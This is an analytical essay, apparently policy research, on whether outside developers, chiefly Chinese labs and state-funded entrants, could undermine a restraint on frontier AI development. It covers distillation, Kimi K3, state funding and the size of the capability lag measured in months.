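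These numbers show that developers want the data, but they don't measure how much the developers' progress depends on it, a limitation that EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes. The three American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that it lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to Chinese talent, evasion of chip controls and distillation. Anthropic thinks stopping the evasion and distillation could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months.

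Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that a frontier model's outputs are an efficient way to get a model to start reasoning but far from the main source of Chinese progress, and that losing them would not hamper that progress massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback if the leaders restrict their models, worst for independent startups and milder for large technology companies with their own data. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says distillation is common across the industry.

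Most of these parties have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the models in question and campaigns for export controls, and SenseTime is among the companies that Anthropic says trained on Claude's outputs. The data is cheap enough that a developer would collect it even for a small benefit, so the volume collected is weaker evidence of dependence. But the companies went to great trouble to get it, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new model suggests that the quality of the model they learn from matters. Distillation probably saves most Chinese developers months rather than determining whether they can compete at all.

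### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

The strongest evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion came three months later, when Moonshot, a Chinese company with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Days earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier," according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the part of software that users see.

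Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from the six to nine that observers had estimated. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Liu reports that by the end of August, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had, like K3, approached Claude's performance on several tasks, although Fable 5 still led several rankings.

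There are several explanations for K3's gains, and they have different consequences for a restraint. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks the model's size accounts for many of them. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is the largest open model so far, and he expects Moonshot to need a while before it can make another such jump in size. He also thinks distillation from Claude, probably from Fable, explains some of the gains but nowhere near all of them. The American agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data.

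Moonshot may also have had more compute than outsiders assumed. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. If Moonshot had similar access, K3 is stronger evidence that export controls leak than that a small developer can overcome a tenfold compute disadvantage. This explanation is little better for advocates of restraint, because either way an outsider is a few months behind the best released models.

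K3 therefore weakens Epoch AI's estimate of how far a follower must trail, but it does not contradict the claim that followers don't take the lead. To pass leaders who restrain themselves, an outsider would have to reach a capability that no company has yet sold or demonstrated, which is harder than what Moonshot did.

### What outsiders lose when the leaders stop

AI developers outside a restraint get part of their progress from the participants' models and research, so a restraint that stops the participants also deprives the outsiders of some of that progress. An oil producer outside a cartel doesn't depend on the cartel in this way. When the cartel cuts output, the outsider can pump as much as before, and the higher price pays for new wells.

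The formula in the previous section gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose that learning from a stronger model divides the compute an outsider needs by m. Without that model, the outsider needs m times as much and has to wait until cheaper hardware and better algorithms make up the difference. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, the extra wait in years is

ln(m) / ln(g)

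| Compute saved by learning from the leaders (m) | Extra wait at g = 3 | Extra wait at g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 times | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 times | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving corresponds roughly to the two middle rows, an extra 10 to 18 months. That would provide much of the year or two that Amodei wants, but only a small part of Lifland's many years. An outsider that can spend m times as much doesn't have to wait, so the effect protects a restraint better against startups than against states or large companies.

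The figures are also closer to a maximum than to an average, because the participants' existing models stay on sale. Outsiders can keep distilling these models until they catch up, and the models can still be useful as teachers after that. Distillers have used Claude to write large numbers of practice tasks and grade the answers, and a model trained on such tasks by reinforcement learning is not limited to copying its teacher.

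Existing models can speed up the research too. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to build training environments and work on model design, and that SenseTime had used it to launch and monitor training runs. A pause on new models would not end this help unless the participants also withdrew it, and Anthropic already bars companies in China from using Claude. Just Security argues that the companies' technical defenses have not been enough and that the American government should add sanctions.

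The defenses also depend on the least careful participant. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect cybersecurity data from Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Participants in a restraint would need common rules on access to their models as well as on training.

### Open-weight models, stolen weights and departing staff

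Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. A user who has downloaded one can distill from it without an account that a company might close. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. Western developers use them as well. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. It could do so legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from using their models' outputs this way.

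Released models give every outsider a minimum level of capability, which is only a few months behind the frontier if K3 is typical. These models lack the withheld capability, so they bring outsiders closer to it but leave them to develop it themselves. The danger is that one outsider does so and publishes the result. Other outsiders could then learn from the new leader as they once learned from the participants, and the restraint would no longer hold them back. This is less likely if Chinese developers keep their best models private, as Alibaba has begun to do.

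Stealing a model's weights could do more damage than any of this, because a thief needs only enough chips to run the model, while an outsider that distills it still has to train its own. There would be no new weights to steal if participants stopped training more capable models. But if they finish training a model and delay its release, as they might under Amodei's proposal to take more time over safeguards, one successful break-in could end the restraint at once.

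Some models are already in that position. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In September it reported that it had seen no attempts to distill that model or its successor, Mythos 5, and that the companies it had caught distilling were targeting its public models. Restricting access seems to have worked against distillation so far, but it does not protect against theft by outsiders or disloyal employees. Amodei's verification plan may add to that risk, since it would give outside evaluators employee-level access at every frontier company.

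Unpublished research is harder to guard than weights because researchers remember it when they change jobs. Epoch AI notes that they already move from leading companies to smaller ones, as some have from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. Most now move toward the leading companies, drawn by high pay and the chance to work at the frontier. A long pause would remove that chance, and a researcher who left knowing which experiments had worked could save an outsider much of the cost of finding out. Participants could keep paying their staff well to do safety research, and governments could restrict some moves abroad, but a free country cannot easily bar people from changing jobs for years at a time.

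## Entrants paid for by states

The fifth premise is that the few outsiders who can pay for frontier AI will either join the restraint or arrive late. High costs deter a company that doubts it will earn the money back, but a government may pay anyway to gain security, independence from foreign suppliers or prestige.

A company will try to reach the withheld capability only if p·V exceeds C, where C is the cost of the attempt, p is its probability of success and V is what success would earn. If C is $5 billion, p is 20% and V is $15 billion, the expected return is $3 billion and the company stays out. A government that also values having the capability at S will try if p·(V + S) exceeds C, which in this example requires S to be more than $10 billion. Restraint probably raises S, because the first state to reach the withheld capability would lead the world instead of matching American companies.

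### Who bears the loss

A state-funded entrant is a developer that gets all or most of its money for compute from a government or sovereign fund. Most large AI developers receive some public help, so the useful test is who loses the money if the model fails.

DeepSeek does not yet meet the definition. Until 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his own hedge fund. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first round with outside investors, including 20 billion yuan from Liang (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The second round brought in 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). State investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% of the first, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Their share across both rounds is about 19%, so private investors would bear about four fifths of a total loss. The Information's *Behind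 DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the new investors, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found two state-owned phone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, in the registration records.

Even state shareholders may not bear the loss on their shares. Wang explains in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors make the company buy back their stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for going public. In about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A state fund with such a contract is more like a lender than an owner, and it puts the same pressure on a company to earn a return as a private investor does. DeepSeek may have been able to refuse such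 terms because investors were competing to fund it.

A sovereign fund's stake in an American developer fails the test more clearly. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. MGX could lose its investment, but other investors bear most of the risk, and OpenAI would take part in any American restraint. The money would help the fringe only if the fund moved it to a developer outside the agreement.

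A public research computer easily passes the test. Swiss universities trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters released in September 2025, on Alps, the country's publicly funded supercomputer, and taxpayers bear the whole loss. But training on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, roughly an eightieth of the compute used for Grok 4. The universities wanted a transparent model for research rather than the most capable one.

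A government that can ignore losses therefore still needs enough money, chips, skilled people and the wish to reach the frontier.

### China's public funds

China mainly uses government guidance funds, which invest state money in favored industries and try to attract private money alongside it. Wang puts their total commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024. That total covers two decades and every favored industry, includes infrastructure partnerships, and counts money promised rather than paid. If all of it went to data centers, it would buy about 28 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

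Funds aimed more directly at AI and chips are much smaller:

| Fund | Size | Gigawatts it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund" for chips, third phase (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | 1.25 |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | 0.4 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | 0.2 |
| Central state-owned companies' fund (2025) | 51 billion yuan ($7.2 billion) | 0.2 |
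| Shanghai's third batch of sub-funds (2026) | 4.7 billion yuan ($0.7 billion) | 0.02 |

These sums overlap, because the AI fund's entire 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the Big Fund (Zhang, 2025). The last two also cover other industries. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025) describes the state-owned companies' fund as one for emerging industries in general, with five years to invest. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) lists 17 sub-funds, only six of them for AI.

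*China announces a state-backed AI fund* (Nover) reports that officials expect the venture fund to attract much more money, about $138 billion, from local governments and private firms. Spread over the planned 20 years, that is $6.9 billion a year, enough to pay for less than a fifth of a gigawatt of computing capacity.

The way this money is distributed also makes it hard to build one large developer. Wang describes how the national fund invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private firms usually manage. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, so money meant to be invested for 15 to 20 years must produce returns within about five. Regions also crowd into the same fields. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many nearly identical. Officials and companies proposed more than 500 data center projects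 in 2023 and 2024. Many of the country's data centers have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped over 100 projects. The state could still overcome this fragmentation by pooling the chips.

Companies do most of China's spending on AI infrastructure. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, based on 13 firms, projects that this spending will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure and enough for 3.7 gigawatts at American prices. The United States will spend about $800 billion on data centers that year. State funds and related institutions supply about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a summary of the same research on the Chinese news portal Phoenix. Their share is 47% for chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned,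 provide another 14%.

The Chinese state thus bears far more of the risk in making chips than in training models. Rhodium Group expects any larger state push to stay focused on chips. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in technologies such as chips, and for the use of AI throughout the economy. Neither aim requires a Chinese company to build the world's most capable model.

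China's biggest shortage is chips. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting them, while Alibaba could use chips of its own design and had better access to data centers abroad. Rhodium Group thinks the shortage eased in 2026, as SMIC made more chips and shipments of Nvidia's H200 began in August. Judging by Kimi K3, talent is a smaller problem. Some developers clearly want to reach the frontier. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, repeatedly told investors in May that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence.

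Researchers disagree about whether money is short as well as chips. Rhodium Group, looking at the whole national buildout, thinks finance also limits Chinese AI investment, because the free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Wang, looking at young companies, thinks the supply of funding is not the binding constraint. Wang's view fits better for reaching a fixed target. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan from private investors in all of 2025. That would pay for five clusters of 100,000 H100-class chips if the companies could buy the chips. A fall in the stock market could end this fundraising, and the government would then have to decide whether to replace the investors.

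### How much the state would have to cover

Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The figures are annualized, meaning recent revenue is scaled up to a year. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, by 张 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the breakdown.

| Developer | Annualized AI revenue, around September 2026 |
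|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The revenue figures for the six Chinese companies add up to about $11 billion. ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures mostly cover selling access to models, so they understate what the two companies earn from AI. DeepSeek's figure is uncertain. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), relaying Rhodium Group's estimates, puts it at $500 million.

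If Beijing wanted one developer to spend as much on compute as Anthropic, about $40 billion a year, the combined revenue of all six companies would cover just over a quarter of that, even if none of it went to serving customers. The state would have to provide at least $29 billion (about 195 billion yuan) a year, which is more than half of the Big Fund's entire third phase.

Reaching a capability level that has stopped rising would cost the state much less. Z.ai's gross margin was about 26% in the first half of 2026, so revenue of $1.8 billion leaves about $470 million after the cost of serving customers. If it spent $5 billion a year on development compute, as OpenAI did in 2024, the gap would be about $4.5 billion a year, or 30 billion yuan, before staff costs. The third phase of the Big Fund could cover that for more than a decade. China can therefore easily afford to fund one developer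 until it reaches a fixed target, but would struggle to keep one level with Anthropic in a race.

The companies earn little partly because they give their models away. In August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and offered the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Within a day, 12 other providers were selling it. By mid-September, 26 were, eight of them for less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. A government that wanted a developer to cover its own costs could tell it to stop releasing weights.

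Entrants may come to need less state money. Z.ai's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, while custom systems installed for clients such as government agencies, state-owned companies and banks fell from 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Chinese developers have still not closed the revenue gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, because those two are growing quickly too. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Under a restraint, outsiders whose models caught up with the participants' models could start taking the participants' customers, and would then depend less on any government.

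### The Gulf, Europe, India and South Korea

The Gulf states have the money but need American permission to buy the chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. Its first gigawatt, built by the Emirati company G42, was meant for OpenAI, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund set up an AI company, Humain, the same month. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or very roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents.

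A cluster that size could match Grok 4's training run in about nine months, but the Gulf's own models have been far smaller. Falcon 180B, which an Abu Dhabi government institute released in 2023, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model from G42 and an Abu Dhabi university, was built on one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The Gulf is therefore short of researchers as well as chips. Much of its money also goes to data centers that American developers will use, which adds computing capacity for the participants in a restraint rather than for developers outside it.

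Europe has the researchers and can buy chips, but has shown less interest in racing. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund (about $21 billion) for four or five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The fund would pay for about half a gigawatt in total, or a tenth of a gigawatt per site. Private partners would supply much of the capital and so bear much of the loss. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest but had not chosen a site. One finished site could train a model on Grok 4's scale, but the plan would give startups, researchers and industry access to the chips instead of assigning them to one developer.

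In India the shortage is money. In March 2024 the government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI program, enough for about 30 megawatts of data center capacity. A year later it chose a startup, Sarvam, to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. At the 25% utilization used earlier, those chips would provide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3% of Grok 4's training compute. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters.

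South Korea has chips and engineers, but its government has set a target below the frontier. In 2025 it promised about 530 billion won ($390 million) to five teams competing to build a national model. The goal is to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. SK Telecom, one of the five, built a model with 519 billion parameters, less than a fifth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 for public projects and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai, partly for use in their factories.

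| State | Public money or plan | In gigawatts | What is shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $47.5 billion, third phase of the Big Fund | 1.25 | Chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 planned | Chips and researchers |
| European Union | $21 billion for gigafactories | 0.55 | The wish to reach the frontier |
| India | $1.25 billion over five years | 0.03 | Money |
| South Korea | $390 million for model teams | 0.01 | The wish to reach the frontier |

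All of these states except China depend on American chip designers for their large clusters. If the American government backed a restraint, it could make future sales conditional on respecting it. China already faces American limits on chip sales and is building its own supply, so the fifth premise depends mainly on what the Chinese government would do.

### Whether Beijing would hold back

Chinese commentators have mostly read the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect a lead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Global Times, quotes several of them. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, says American companies grew nervous as Chinese models improved, and predicts that none will really slow down. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, thinks the talk of risk gives AI companies an excuse for huge investments that have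 not yet produced a decisive advantage. The Global Times is state-run and chooses which experts to quote, but their reading has some basis, since Amodei's September essay called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, along with action against distillation.

The official response was milder. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance, and called for joint development of AI for everyone's benefit. Guo neither accepted nor ruled out a slowdown.

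Even a Chinese government that believed in the risk might reject the terms. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that binds both countries.

The form of the restraint affects how serious this objection is. If both countries develop at half speed, a Chinese lag of six months becomes a year, because China needs twice as long to make the same progress. If both countries instead stop at a fixed level of capability, China can reach that level and eliminate the lag. The second arrangement should be easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington, which would give up its lead.

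Salib and Goldstein's proposal also uses export controls differently from advocates of pacing, who want them to keep China behind while American companies slow down. If Washington used the controls as a threat and relaxed them in return for a Chinese signature, the most dangerous outsider would join the restraint, but a barrier to entry would be lost at the same time. The restraint would then depend on verification, because China would have more chips to cheat with. American policy has yet to settle on either use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute, and predicts something in between.

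Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, questions how much the United States needs Beijing's consent to slow down. His title refers to the Soviet missile lead that American politicians feared in the late 1950s and that turned out not to exist. He argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down overestimate China's capabilities. China's lag in compute supports his argument, but the evidence on models is less favorable to it. Kimi K3 came within months of the best American models, and Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. A gap this small does not show that China could take the lead, but it would give the United States little time to find out whether China could.

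Beijing also appears to take loss of control seriously. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025 Chinese authorities issued a safety framework that added preventing loss of control to its principles. By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Xi and Donald Trump, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

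Such statements are easy to make, and a government can fear an uncontrolled AI while fearing an American one more. Its spending is better evidence of its intentions, but still ambiguous. A government might fund chip factories to become independent of American suppliers, without planning to race, or to prepare to race once it has the chips.

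## How small and how slow the outside fringe is

According to the argument, AI's outside fringe is smaller and slower than the fringes that broke commodity agreements. Size and speed can vary independently, so the two claims need separate tests. The catch-up lag measures speed. For size, it helps to count the outsiders who can train a model at most a year behind the frontier, because they could catch up before even a short restraint had served its purpose.

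### Measuring the lag

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on its capability index and finds how long ago the leading American model last scored no better, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months through the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

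The lag changes abruptly when a company releases a model. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and American companies had passed its score seven months earlier. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. Anyone planning a restraint should therefore pay more attention to the shortest lags than to the average.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this lag should be close to the Chinese one. It is shorter than the Chinese lag partly because Epoch AI used a more lenient rule, which counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of many trials. In each trial, Epoch AI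 resampled its benchmark scores and recalculated the index. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The same data also give a longer lag of about seven months, with a range of six to nine. The best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the frontier (90% range 7 to 11), and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. All three figures describe the same models over the same five months. The four-month lag goes back only to the last day when the frontier model was not clearly better than the open one, given the noise in the scores. The seven-month lag is more relevant to a restraint, because an outsider has to close the whole gap.

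### Percentages and private tests

Many reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. The 2.7% that Qi cited in the Global Times comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), it was Claude Opus 4.6's lead over ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 in March. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, about 40 points more than Dola-Seed-2.0. As with chess ratings, only the differences between scores have meaning, so dividing the gap by 1,503 is not very informative. If the leaderboard uses the usual chess formula, a 40-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. They preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini about as often.

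Bloomberg Intelligence, which uses a different ranking, put the gap between the US and China at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state-run newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These percentages suggest that the gap narrowed during 2026, but converting them into months requires knowing how quickly the leaders' scores were rising on the same scale.

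Developers can also make the gap look smaller by tuning their models to well-known public tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, probably for this reason. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model, released in April, level with American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran nine tests, including two that developers could not have trained on, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

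In July CAISI tested another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in much the same way. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed its model between two Claude models that were one and two months old. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
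| Stanford mathematics contest | Yes | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 32 | 39 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44 | 42 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46 | not given | 79 |

Tuning cannot explain the whole pattern, since the hacking challenges are public and the Chinese models still did badly on them. Difficulty also matters, because all three models answer nearly every question in the mathematics contest, so it can't measure how far apart they are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models of every period by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time.

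CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls and might welcome evidence that China is behind. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA. Its estimates are also close to Epoch AI's. American companies had passed GLM-5.2's score on Epoch AI's index seven months before the model came out.

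### The gap in the second half of 2026

Estimates of the lag disagree most for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot, which developed K3, chose 35 benchmarks with a similar slant. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but none covered hacking, biology or long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model.

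Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found the same pattern before K3 came out. The open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. But the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

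Between those dates the leaders moved ahead again. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and two other American models scored higher (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). K3 had scored 157. If no Chinese developer had a better model by then, the gap was at least nine points, or more than seven months of progress at the recent rate. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, China's immature chip technology and the crackdown on distillation. Raschka's figure of three months, published a week later, suggests that the lag had not yet grown that long.

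The lag also varies by skill. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found K3 significantly below the newest models. But scaling01 notes that K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill can speed up a developer's own research, so outsiders are close to the leaders in an ability that helps them catch up in others.

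| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
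| Barry | GLM-5.3 on hacking, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |

Most of the broad measures of the lag fall between four and eight months. The shorter figures come from K3's score on an index weighted toward the tasks it does best, and from a count that began soon after a new Moonshot release. A cautious planner would assume a lag of four months for general ability and perhaps six for hacking.

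### Models nobody has released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true gap is probably larger. Anthropic's employees, for example, had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers also test their models before releasing them, though scaling01 thinks the American companies' safety testing takes about a month longer.

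Scaling01 also separates two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leaders were where the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present position. If the gap is G points, the leaders gain v points a year and the follower gains w, then

backward-looking lag = G/v, forward-looking lag = G/w

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only when both sides improve at the same speed. A restraint depends on the forward-looking lag, because the leaders have stopped or slowed and only the outsider's speed matters. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because the forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

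Scaling01 made such a forecast for Mythos Preview, which would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. On the overall Chinese trend, a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On Moonshot's own, steeper trend, it would take 8.6 months. Both lags are much longer than K3's backward-looking lag of about five months, partly because K3 was well above the Chinese trend line, and that jump is treated in the forecasts as partly luck.

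### How many outsiders are close

To be within a year of the frontier in mid-August 2026, a model had to match GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and had led the index a year earlier. Ten developers in Epoch AI's data had such a model: the five largest American ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), four Chinese developers, and Thinking Machines, a smaller American company.

The next table gives the best score of each main developer outside the big five. The lag is the time from the release of the first American model with at least that score to the release of the developer's model.

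| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 6.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 6.9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniMax | M3 | 147.8 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 14.1 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 16.3 |

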